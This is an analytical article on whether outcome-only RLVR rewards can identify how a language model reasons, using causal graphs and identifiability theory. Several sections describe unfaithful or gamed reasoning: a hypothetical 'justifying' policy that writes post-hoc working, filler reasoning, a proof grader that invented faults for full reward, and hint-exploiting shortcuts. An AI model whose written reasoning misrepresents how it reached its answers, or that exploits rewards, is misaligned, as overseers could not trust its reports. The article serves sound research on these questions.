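# Can outcome-only rewards identify the reasoning process a model uses?

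## Outcome rewards, reasoning processes and identifiability

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes some reasoning and then an answer, the program checks the answer, and the training algorithm makes responses with correct answers more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, programming and logic, where answers are easy to check.

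In its plain form, an outcome-only reward depends only on the model's answer, not on what the model wrote before it. But people often want to know how the model reached the answer, such as whether a model that gets sums right is adding, recalling or using a clue in the question. When data record only the results of a mechanism, statisticians ask whether the mechanism is identifiable, meaning whether it can be determined from those data. Their definitions, and the graphs used in causal inference, apply to language models with little change.

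### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Suppose a model produces four responses to the question "What is 17 × 24?", whose correct answer is 408. The first calculates 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them to get 408. The second calculates 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracts 17 to get 408. The third writes 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, which are both wrong, but the errors cancel and the sum is still 408. The fourth ends in 398. A verifier, the program that assigns the reward, checks only the final number in each response, so it gives the first three a 1 and the fourth a 0. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the general form of this training loop, which samples a question, generates several candidate solutions, scores each 1 or 0, and then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded solutions more likely.

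The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models after their initial pretraining. Earlier practice was to score responses with a second neural network, called a reward model. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a simple check. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level math word problems, the check extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the reference answer. A match earned 10 points rather than 1, and a penalty kept the model from drifting too far from where it started, but the principle is the same as above.

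How the reward reaches the reasoning depends on the algorithm. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used one called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question (16 in that case) and converts each reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For the four responses to 17 × 24, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets roughly +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. GRPO uses this number to raise or lower the probability of the whole response, including its reasoning. The response with two false products therefore gets the same +0.58 as the two with sound reasoning.

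The DeepSeek team rewarded correct final answers and deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning, hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the training of the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that when the reward is 1 or 0, the training objective reduces to the probability that the verifier accepts a sampled output.

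All of these are outcome rewards, computed from the final answer alone. A process reward is computed from the steps that lead to the answer. In the example, it would penalize "17 × 20 = 350" whatever came afterwards. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two. Outcome rewards are hard to game when the verifier is trustworthy, but they are sparse and give no direct information about which steps helped. Process rewards are denser, but they usually come from a learned model, which can be biased and which the model in training can learn to exploit. The DeepSeek team did not use neural reward models, outcome or process, for its reasoning tasks because of this risk of exploitation.

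Researchers compared outcome and process supervision before the term RLVR existed. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on final answers and another on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. Each reward model then picked the best of many candidate solutions to hard mathematics problems. The step-trained model did clearly better, and its picks were correct on 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. Lightman and colleagues also noted that answer checking misgrades solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. But they never used either reward model to train the generator, so their result concerns how well reasoning can be judged and leaves open what reasoning a generator would learn.

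Later systems score more, but not all, of the reasoning process. *VeriLogic* (2026), which trains models on logic problems, gives separate rewards for the conclusion of each line of reasoning, for a submitted proof, and for whether these agree with the final decision. It checks explicit verdicts and proof results but does not verify every sentence of the reasoning.

### Identifiability and observational equivalence

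Suppose someone knows that a + b = 10 and wants to know a. It could be 3, with b = 7, or 9, with b = 1. If they had noisy measurements whose average is a + b instead of the exact sum, a million of them would determine the sum very precisely but would not narrow down a at all, because the problem is the kind of data rather than the amount.

Dufour and Hsiao (2006) give the standard definitions. A structure is a full specification of how the data arise, here a pair of values for a and b. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the data. A model is a set of candidate structures, and it is identifiable if no two of them are observationally equivalent. To cover partial knowledge, they also call a function of the unknowns identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent structures. So the sum a + b is identifiable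 from measurements of it, even though a is not. Asking whether "the data identify the mechanism" therefore makes little sense until we specify which feature of the mechanism we mean.

A new kind of measurement or an assumption can resolve the a + b problem. If we also measure a − b = 4, then a = 7. We could instead assume that a = b, but the answer would be only as reliable as that assumption. Sometimes the data leave a small, well-defined ambiguity. If a + b = 10 and ab = 21, we know the two numbers are 3 and 7, but not which one is a. Statisticians would call the pair identifiable up to swapping the labels.

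Whether two models are equivalent also depends on which data can be collected. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes global equivalence from equivalence relative to a policy. Globally equivalent models assign equal probability to every possible history, while models equivalent relative to a policy need to match only on histories that the policy can generate. Two models can be equivalent relative to a policy and differ on histories it never generates. Data from that policy is equally likely under both models, so an observer who starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of one model will still have those odds after any amount of it.

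Multiplication gives examples of both. A model that splits 24 into 20 + 4 and a model that treats it as 25 − 1 would give the same answer to every multiplication question if neither made a mistake. A model that has memorised the training questions matches them on those questions, but perhaps not on others.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered the outcome-reward problem while training a model to grade mathematical proofs. This verifier read each proof, listed its faults and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded it for matching human experts' scores and keeping to the required format, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score while inventing faults. They then added a reward for the quality of the fault-finding, judged by another trained model. Average quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed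 the same. The quality figures come from the same judge that supplied the extra reward, so they may overstate the improvement somewhat. Still, the result illustrates non-identifiability in practice, because the scores were equally accurate before and after the change despite a measurable difference in how the verifier reached them.

### Causal graphs, interventions and environments

A notation for mechanisms helps define "how it got there". In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) use the structural causal model. It consists of a set of variables, a function for each variable that computes its value from some of the others and from background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Its causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B if A is an input to B's function. An intervention replaces one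 variable's function, for instance with a constant, and leaves all the other functions unchanged.

Their clinic example shows why intervening differs from observing. Patients' ages are scaled to lie evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover under treatment 0 if they are younger than 0.4, and under treatment 1 if they are younger than, say, 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 do. If the clinic instead assigned treatments regardless of age, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. The records make the worse treatment look better because age influences both the prescription and the recovery.

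An environment is a training or test condition with its own distribution of cases, produced by changing some variables or mechanisms but not others. A second clinic that prescribes by coin toss is another environment because it has a different prescribing rule but the same biology. In a multiple-choice arithmetic test, one environment might always list the correct option last and another might shuffle the options. A model that always picks the last option uses a shortcut that earns full marks in the first environment and fails in the second.

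Graphs also show which variables carry information about each other. The rule for determining this from a graph is d-separation, which is based on three small patterns.

- In a chain, A → B → C, the ends are generally dependent, and conditioning on B makes them independent. Rain wets the road and a wet road lengthens braking distances; given how wet the road is, news of rain adds nothing about braking.
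- In a fork, A ← B → C, the same holds. Age affects both a child's shoe size and reading ability, but among children of one age shoe size is no guide to reading.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, it is the other way round. A and C are independent until one conditions on B or on something that B affects. Flat batteries and empty tanks have nothing to do with each other, but if a car will not start and the tank is full, a flat battery becomes more likely.

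A set of variables d-separates two others if conditioning on it blocks every path between them. As Bareinboim and colleagues state the theorem, d-separated variables are independent given that set in every distribution compatible with the graph, while variables that are not d-separated are dependent in at least one. A graph alone can therefore show that one variable carries no further information about another once the set is known, but it cannot guarantee that one does.

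For a language model under an outcome reward the graph needs four variables: the question X, the written reasoning Z, the answer Y and the reward R. Its arrows are X → Z, X → Y, Z → Y, X → R and Y → R. The model reads the question and writes reasoning; it then produces an answer with both the question and the reasoning in view. The verifier needs the question as well as the answer, since 408 is right for 17 × 24 and wrong for 17 × 25. The part of the graph inside the model matches the factorisation that *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) uses for reasoning followed by an answer, which in these letters is

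$$p(z, y \mid x) = p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

An arrow means only that one variable may influence another. The graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. A model that ignores its own written reasoning therefore still fits this graph, because the arrow Z → Y can be present without having any effect. The important missing arrow is Z → R. Without it, the reward is independent of the reasoning once the question and the answer are fixed. A process reward adds this arrow. Training runs sometimes add a weak version of it by rewarding the form of the reasoning rather than its quality. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also rewarded for enclosing its reasoning in the required tags, and DeepSeek-R1 for writing it in a single language.

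### Four meanings of "the reasoning process"

When people ask whether a reward determines a model's reasoning process, they may mean any of four things by "reasoning process". The first is the function from questions to answers, or what the model would reply to each possible question, however it gets there. The second is the set of input features the answer depends on, such as the two numbers in a sum or a hint next to them. The third is the causal role of the written reasoning, or whether changing the text would change the answer. The fourth is the internal algorithm, which is the computation in the network's activations, whether or not the text describes it.

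Two models can give nearly identical answers but reach them differently. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 on addition, among other tasks. GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.998 and DeepSeek-R1 of 0.996, so a verifier that checked only their answers to plain sums would reward them almost equally. When the prompt included a remark of the form "I think the answer is w", with w a wrong number, GPT-4 fell to 0.826 and DeepSeek-R1 only to 0.978. GPT-4's answers evidently depended on the remark, which is irrelevant to the sum. When random text replaced the worked steps before the answer, GPT-4 stayed at 0.994, so it could do without its written steps on this task, whereas DeepSeek-R1 relied on the replaced text and fell to 0.278.

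The second result has two limitations. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long passage of thinking before it sets out its steps, and randomising that passage alone left its accuracy at 0.994, so the collapse in accuracy concerns the steps nearest the answer. Random text is also unlike anything either model would normally write, so the experiment shows that the steps can control the answer, but is weaker evidence about how much they do so in ordinary use.

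The two models agreed only on the unaltered sums. An answer depends on a feature if changing the feature would change the answer, so two models that agreed on every possible input, including those with misleading remarks, would depend on the same features. They could still differ in the role of the written reasoning and in the internal algorithm.

The accuracies in the addition experiment don't identify the network's internal algorithm. One network might add column by column and carry, while another might combine a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit, and both could print the same lines about carrying the one. In the graph, the algorithm is the functions behind the arrows into Z and Y rather than another node, and many different functions share one graph. Researchers have to intervene inside the network to study the algorithm. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026)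 does this for models whose intermediate steps are vectors of numbers rather than words. It overwrites the vector at a chosen step, lets the rest of the computation run, and records what happens to the answer.

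## Why answer rewards cannot separate processes that give the same answers

In the causal graph of an outcome reward, no arrow runs from the written reasoning Z to the reward R. That missing arrow is enough to show that the reward cannot favour one process over another when both give the same answers equally often. The argument has five steps:

1. The verifier reads only the question X and the answer Y.
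2. So once we know the question and the answer, the reasoning carries no further information about the reward.
3. A model's expected reward therefore depends only on p(y | x), the probability that it gives answer y to question x.
4. Many combinations of reasoning and answering produce the same p(y | x).
5. The reward cannot rank those combinations.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. It describes a hypothetical case in which two pieces of reasoning end in the same answer, but one mistakes a correlation for a cause. Both earn the same reward because the reward depends only on the answer and the answer key. The longer version of the argument shows where a developer could break it.

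### From the verifier to the expected reward

Step 2 is a claim about d-separation, and we can check it by tracing every path between Z and R. The chain Z → Y → R is blocked once we condition on Y, and the fork Z ← X → R is blocked once we condition on X. Either one blocks Z ← X → Y → R. The awkward path is Z → Y ← X → R, which has a collider at Y, so conditioning on Y opens it there. But the same path forks at X, and conditioning on X closes it again. No path stays open, which gives

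$$p(r \mid x, y, z) = p(r \mid x, y).$$

We need to know both the question and the answer before the reasoning gives no further information about the reward. If we know that the answer was 408 but don't know the question, working that begins "17 × 25" suggests that the question was 17 × 25 and the answer was wrong, so we learn something about the reward. If we know the question but not the answer, a reward is more likely when the working is sound. An outcome reward can therefore shape the reasoning, but only through the answers the reasoning leads to.

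For step 3, call the model a policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. Let ρ(x) be the share of training questions that are x, and r(x, y) the reward for answering y. Averaging over questions, texts and answers gives the expected reward:

$$J = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_z p(z \mid x) \sum_y p(y \mid x, z)\, r(x, y).$$

Since r(x, y) does not contain z, we can carry out the sum over z first:

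$$J = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y r(x, y)\, p(y \mid x), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up the problem in much the same way. It treats the chain of thought as a latent variable, which the objective averages over without scoring. When the reward is 1 or 0, J is the pass rate (the probability of a correct answer) averaged over the questions.

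Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same sum over z in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*. They point out that it averages over all the reasoning the model might write, so it is not the probability of each answer when the model has to respond without thinking. They also allow for questions with several acceptable answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The reward then depends only on the total probability of the acceptable answers, so it does not fully determine even p(y | x).

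Step 4 needs only a small example. Suppose that, when asked for 17 × 24, a model writes one of two texts, either working that ends in 408 or working that ends in 398. Let u be the probability of the 408 text, v the probability of answering 408 after it, and w the probability of answering 408 after the other text. The pass rate is

$$uv + (1-u)w.$$

A pass rate of 0.8 gives one equation in three unknowns, so it can't determine all three. The rate is 0.8 if u = 0.8, v = 1 and w = 0, in which case the answer always follows the text. It is also 0.8 if u = 0.5 and v = w = 0.8, in which case the text makes no difference. Many cases in between give the same rate, such as u = 0.9, v = 0.85 and w = 0.35.

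### Three policies that are right 80% of the time

In a hypothetical example, three policies answer the same ten multiplication questions, and each policy always gives the same response to a given question. All three get the same eight questions right and give the same wrong answers to the other two.

- The computing policy works out the product in its text and then reports the total it has written.
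- The justifying policy settles on an answer inside the network while processing the question. It then writes working that leads to that answer. Suppose this working is word for word what the computing policy writes.
- The ignoring policy also settles on an answer from the question alone, but its text is always the same line of filler, such as "Let me work through this carefully."

Each policy earns an average reward of (8 × 1 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.8. Suppose an experimenter intervenes on Z by replacing the text just before the policy answers. For 17 × 24, the new text might contain a mistake and end in 398. The computing policy then answers 398, while the other two still answer 408. If the experimenter does this for all ten questions, first with working that ends in a wrong total and then with correct working, the accuracies are as follows.

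| Policy | Own text | Wrong working substituted | Correct working substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Justifying | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ignoring | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The intervention separates the computing policy from the justifying and ignoring policies. Reading the text would not separate the computing policy from the justifying one, because the two produce identical transcripts on every question. They differ only in what they would answer after a text that neither would have written for that question. Reading the text does identify the ignoring policy, which the intervention does not distinguish from the justifying one.

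Policies like the last two also occur in practice. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained models with RLVR and found tasks where cutting the reasoning short barely changed the answer.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) suggests that a model might end up there by discovering a low-effort strategy of retrieving or guessing the answer and then writing a plausible justification. This is possible, but it relies on an assumption about which strategies are easy for models. An outcome reward doesn't penalise effort, so it doesn't favour the justifying policy over the computing one. The five steps show that both policies earn the same reward, but not which one training will produce.

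This indifference still matters if the developer cares about the process. Xu splits the reward a developer wants into the part used in training and a missing part. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training part but passes up an equally rewarded choice that would do better on the missing part. Xu proves that if the policy reaches the situation where that choice arises, it is strictly worse than it could be under the full reward. In the example, suppose the developer values an answer at an extra 0.2 if it came from the written working. The computing policy would then be worth 1.0 and the justifying policy 0.8, even though both earned the same reward in training.

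### Rewards that depend on the text

The most direct way to make the argument fail is to let the reward depend on Z, as a process reward does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version that adds up separate scores for the steps, where each score can depend on the question and everything written up to that point. The sum over z then no longer reduces to p(y | x), so two policies with the same answers can earn different rewards.

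Much cruder additions to the reward also create an arrow from Z to R. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.01 for every line of text, and that the working takes three lines while the filler takes one. The computing and justifying policies now earn 0.77 and the ignoring policy earns 0.79, so the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy whose text is useless. If the developer instead added a format reward of 0.1 for putting the reasoning inside the right tags, all three would rise to 0.9 and remain tied. A reward with an arrow from Z to R can therefore distinguish processes, but whether it does, and which process scores higher, depends on what it measures.

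A tiny addition to the reward can greatly change which policy is optimal. Xu considers a rule that chooses uniformly at random among the best options. If three options tie, each has probability 1/3. If one then receives a bonus, however small, it becomes the only best option and its probability jumps to 1, although the achievable reward has barely changed. Xu's result concerns exact optima, which real training may not reach, so a small bonus may have a smaller effect in practice. Still, when many processes tie on correctness, an incidental length or format term in the reward may determine which one is favored.

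A limit on response length, by contrast, still leaves the reward dependent only on X and Y, because a response that runs out of room before reaching an answer scores 0 for the missing answer. The limit penalises policies that need long working only by making them less accurate. Penalties for drifting from the starting model can also separate tied policies, as can the way the training algorithm turns rewards into updates, but neither is part of the outcome reward.

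A verifier that grades the written reasoning would mark down the ignoring policy, but it must give the computing and justifying policies the same grade because they write the same words. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem process aliasing, in which different internal processes earn the same reward because they produce text that looks the same. In signal processing, aliasing occurs when two different signals give identical samples. The name also suits the coarser problem with outcome rewards, where even processes that write quite different texts earn the same reward if their answers match.

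Han and colleagues support the idea with a short proof about attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. Each position has a list of numbers called a value vector, and a matrix A of attention weights determines how much each position draws on the others. The output is AV, where V is the matrix of value vectors. They prove that when the text is long enough compared with the length of the value vectors, a different valid matrix A′ gives the same output, AV = A′V. For example, if two positions have identical value vectors, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the output.

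The algebra is sound, but the result is modest. The argument changes the weights in a single attention operation. It does not show that training could produce two networks that differ in this way, or that anyone would call them different ways of reasoning. The justifying policy better illustrates why the problem matters, because it responds differently when someone changes its text. Han and colleagues propose rewarding the network's internal states as well.

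### Why more questions of the same kind do not help

With only a few questions, chance can hide a real difference between two policies. If one is right 80% of the time and another 81%, a test of a hundred questions will often rank them in the wrong order, because each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With a million questions, the error falls to about 0.04 points, which is small enough to tell which policy is better.

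More data would not reveal a difference in accuracy between the computing and justifying policies. If a developer tested both on the same million questions, drawn from a large pool on which they always agreed, each would score very close to 80%, and the two scores would be exactly equal.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) proves a more general version of this point. It constructs a family of causal systems whose observable behavior can be described in a fixed number of bits, while describing the effects of interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the system's size. Even infinite observational data can therefore leave out most of the causal facts. Because the family was designed to make this gap large, the result does not establish how large the gap is for a typical language model.

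Different questions can help only if the candidate processes would answer them differently. For instance, they can expose a policy that has memorised its answers.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Causal inference has a general theorem about the gap between observing a system and knowing how it would respond to a change. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) starts from three layers of questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Observational questions are about which things occur together, such as how often treated patients recover. Interventional questions are about the effect of an action, such as how many patients would recover if everyone received the treatment. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have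 lived without it.

Knowing a higher layer is enough to know the lower ones. For example, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes observation as the result of an empty intervention, one that changes nothing. The theorem is about inferring higher layers from lower ones.

One of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues' examples shows the difficulty. In a hospital's records, half the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and the two facts are statistically unrelated. One explanation is that the treatment does nothing and recovery is a coin toss. But there is another. Suppose there are four equally common types of patient:

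- Some receive the treatment and die anyway.
- Some receive it and recover.
- Some do not receive it and recover anyway.
- Some do not receive it and die, but would have recovered with it.

The records are the same under both explanations. But if everyone received the treatment, half would recover under the first and three quarters under the second. The records cannot show the benefit because the only patients who would benefit are never treated.

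A higher layer of a structural causal model collapses to a lower one if every model that has the same observed variables and matches the original on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. Data from the lower layer would then answer every question about the higher layer. By the causal hierarchy theorem, the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being in it. The interventional layer never collapses to the observational one, because there is always another model that fits the same observations but predicts a different effect for some intervention.

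Experiments have a similar limit. If a treatment saved half of the patients, who would have died without it, and killed the other half, who would have lived, a randomised trial would find a 50% recovery rate in both the treated and untreated groups. It would find the same rates if the treatment did nothing. We cannot tell from these rates whether a patient who died after treatment was killed by it or would have died anyway.

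The theorem shows that observations alone are not enough to answer every interventional question, but Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible. Observations may be enough to answer a particular interventional question when combined with assumptions, such as a known causal graph. Much of the field consists of working out which assumptions are enough.

### How far the theorem applies to language models

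Outcome rewards pose a similar problem. The computing and justifying policies write the same text, including the answer, so they receive the same reward, but they would behave differently if someone changed the text. Chang and Geng use the theorem to argue that outcome-based training cannot distinguish reasoning about associations from reasoning about interventions when both give the same output.

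The five steps do not depend on the theorem. They follow from the reward being a function of the question and the answer, and they would hold even if observational data settled every causal question. The theorem shows that the three-policy example is not a rare exception. However, "almost all models" refers to models drawn from a smooth distribution. Pretraining and the network's architecture make some processes far more likely than others, and the theorem does not describe that distribution.

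An outcome reward also carries some interventional information. The developer chooses the questions independently of what the model is about to do, so the answers show the effect of intervening on X. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues accordingly place reinforcement learning in the interventional layer of the hierarchy. But the reward does not cover interventions that alter the written reasoning or the network's internal state while the question stays the same, so it cannot show how the answer would change if the text were different.

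An outcome reward separates associational from causal reasoning on questions where the two lead to different answers. In the clinic's records, the worse of two treatments looked better because doctors prescribed by age. If a model were asked in training which treatment would cure more patients if everyone received it, simply comparing recovery rates in the records would lead it to the wrong answer, and it would lose the reward. Chang and Geng's further conclusion, that outcome-based training introduces no interventional signal at all, is therefore too strong.

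Their separation theorem is about whether an agent can learn the right causal model of the world, a question related to but different from which process produces the agent's answers. Suppose a hidden cause affects two variables, neither of which affects the other. An agent whose reward depends only on those two variables cannot rule out that one causes the other. An agent that sets the first variable itself and records what happens to the second can eventually rule it out, given some standard assumptions. Chang and Geng tested the resulting reward in a simulation and left training a language model with it to future work.

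The biggest difference from the hospital is that an experimenter can rerun a trained model after changing something, whereas doctors cannot treat a patient, rewind, and then withhold the treatment. An experimenter with access to the network can repeat the same question with one line of the reasoning changed, and can fix the random numbers used in sampling so that nothing else varies. Processes that earn the same outcome reward may therefore be easy to distinguish after training. Distinguishing them does not change what the reward favoured, unless the developer feeds the results back into training.

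The choice of intervention also matters. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies how far one has to move from observed conditions to resolve this kind of ambiguity, and treats the set of permitted interventions as an explicit part of the problem. In the multiplication example, changing the total immediately reveals which policy computes the answer, but rewording the text without changing its total might leave all three policies' answers the same.

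### What outcome rewards do constrain

An outcome reward does constrain the answers to the training questions. If every question has one acceptable answer and a policy earns the maximum reward on all of them, we know its answers to those questions. This rules out any process that would have answered any of them differently.

High accuracy also limits which answers can follow the text the model writes. In the example with two possible texts, a pass rate of 1 means that every text the model might write must lead to the answer 408. If it sometimes writes working that ends in 398, it must ignore or correct that total before it answers. The reward does not limit what the model would do after a text it never writes, which is where the computing and justifying policies differ.

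Outcome-only rewards constrain reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Guessing between two options earns the reward half the time, but guessing a three-digit number succeeds on average once in 900 attempts. Careless reasoning is therefore a poor way to earn rewards in mathematics, even if the verifier checks only the answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found evidence of this on 500 mathematics problems. A language model compared solutions from various other models with reference solutions, judging both the answer and the validity of the steps. The two judgements rarely disagreed, which the paper attributes to the large number of possible solutions, since this makes it hard to reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

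This is good evidence that correct answers and valid-looking working usually go together in mathematics. It does not show that the working produced the answers. The judge assessed only what the models wrote, so it would have given the justifying policy the same marks as the computing one.

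## What task difficulty and the training algorithm add to the reward

Two policies that always give the same answers earn the same outcome reward. But developers start from one model and change it in small steps, rather than choosing between finished policies, and those steps may lead to sound reasoning much more often than to anything else. If so, training would select sound reasoning even though the reward did not identify it.

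Suppose 95 of 100 training runs produce models that add column by column, and the other five produce models that get the same sums right in another way. We could reasonably predict that the next run will produce a model that adds column by column. But we couldn't use that run's reward to check the prediction, because the reward would be the same whichever method the model had learned.

The strongest argument for outcome training is that sound reasoning usually gets more answers right than flawed reasoning, so rewarding right answers should make sound reasoning more common.

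### How a chain gains or loses probability

Take a single question, and call each piece of reasoning the model might write a chain. Let π(z) be the probability that the model writes chain z, and q(z) the probability that it then answers correctly. The pass rate is

$$\bar q = \sum_z \pi(z)\, q(z).$$

Now give each chain an adjustable score θ_z, with π(z) proportional to the exponential of the score. Raising one score makes that chain likelier and takes probability from all the others in proportion to what they had. The effect on the pass rate is

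$$\frac{\partial \bar q}{\partial \theta_z} = \pi(z)\,\bigl[q(z) - \bar q\bigr].$$

A policy-gradient algorithm changes a model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. It therefore raises the score of a chain that succeeds more often than average and lowers the score of one that succeeds less often. In GRPO, the advantage is an estimate of the difference between a chain's success rate and the average, computed from a sample of responses and divided by the standard deviation of their rewards.

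Suppose a model writes a sound chain half the time and a flawed one half the time, and the sound chain has a success rate of 0.9 and the flawed one 0.6. The average is 0.75, so the sound chain has an advantage of 0.15 and the flawed one −0.15. If the success rates stay fixed, training keeps raising the sound chain's probability towards 1.

If both chains succeed 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.9 for any mixture of the two, and both advantages are zero. A model that starts with 30% sound chains will, on average, still have 30% after training. Individual runs can drift either way because one chain may happen to do better in a small sample.

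Real networks do not have a separate score for every chain, so an update that makes one chain more likely also affects similar chains, including those for other questions. This helps sound methods. A model can get 17 × 24 right by adding the incorrect products 350 and 58, because the errors cancel, but the same kinds of errors will rarely give the right answer to the next question.

### What the starting model supplies

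Many training recipes subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is a strength β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. For one question, the objective is

$$\sum_{z,y} \pi(z,y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z,y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y \mid x)}\right].$$

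Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, state the best policy for this type of objective. In the notation used here it is

$$\pi^*(z,y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{N(x)},$$

where N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check it, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log N(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest when π = π*.

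The exponential depends on the question and the answer but not on the chain. Adding up over chains multiplies the probability of answer y by the same factor, so when we divide to get the probability of a chain given the answer, the factor cancels:

$$\pi^*(z \mid x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,y).$$

Among responses that reach a given answer, the trained model therefore uses each chain exactly as often as the starting model did. In the example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, we can choose β so that a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by 10.

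| Response | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chain, right answer | 0.45 | 0.581 |
| Flawed chain, right answer | 0.30 | 0.387 |
| Sound chain, wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Flawed chain, wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.026 |

The pass rate rises from 75% to about 97%, but the share of correct answers that follow a sound chain of reasoning stays at 60%. Weakening the penalty would bring the pass rate closer to 100% without changing that share.

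This result differs from the earlier calculation, where the sound chain's probability went to 1, because that calculation held the success rates fixed. Here the policy can also change its answer after a flawed chain, and the flawed chain's success rate climbs from 0.6 to about 0.94. Training can raise the reward by making flawed reasoning rarer or by making the answer depend on it less. If the model could only report the total in its text, training could not use the second method, and with a weak enough penalty almost all chains would be sound.

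The penalty makes the best output distribution unique, much as assuming a = b determines both numbers when we know only that a + b = 10. But the extra information comes from the reference model. The penalty also depends only on the probabilities of the text and answers a model produces, so it does not distinguish the computing policy from the justifying policy.

In practice, training stops before the exact optimum, and some recipes omit the penalty. Still, some evidence suggests that training changes a model's outputs more than the internal processing that produces them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improved arithmetic by altering the final output distribution, without reshaping the network's internal representations of reasoning errors.

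### The theorem that RLVR rewards correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned the intuition about success rates into a theorem. They call a chain correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let p be the share of correct chains, s their success rate and f the success rate of incorrect chains. The key assumption, which they call logical coherence, is that s > f. With a large enough group of responses whose rewards are not all the same, the expected GRPO advantages are

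$$\frac{(1-p)(s-f)}{\sigma} \quad\text{for correct chains and}\quad -\frac{p(s-f)}{\sigma} \quad\text{for incorrect ones},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so they conclude that training steadily increases p. They justify the assumption by the logical habits that models acquire in pretraining, and acknowledge that it can fail when a model's biases happen to produce right answers.

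The proof is valid, but it would work for any property of the favoured chains that correlates with higher success, not only logical correctness. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" with "long" to explain why responses grow during training. We could also replace it with "uses a hint that gives away the answer".

The assumption also has to stay true during training. Suppose half of a model's chains are sound and succeed 90% of the time. Another 40% are careless and succeed 50% of the time, and the last 10% use a shortcut that always succeeds. Together, the flawed chains succeed 60% of the time, well below 90%, so the theorem applies at the start. But if the success rates are fixed and we gradually weaken the KL penalty, the optimal share of sound chains rises from 50% to about 70%, then falls towards zero because the shortcut has the highest success rate. By then the shortcut makes up most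 of the flawed group, which now succeeds more often than the sound group.

Wen and colleagues' experiments address a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that seemed to be evidence against RLVR. The finding concerns Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K responses has the right answer. RLVR raises Pass@K when K is 1, but the starting model often catches up when K is large. Wen and colleagues argue that many of the correct answers the starting model finds only after many attempts are not real solutions. This is plausible on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

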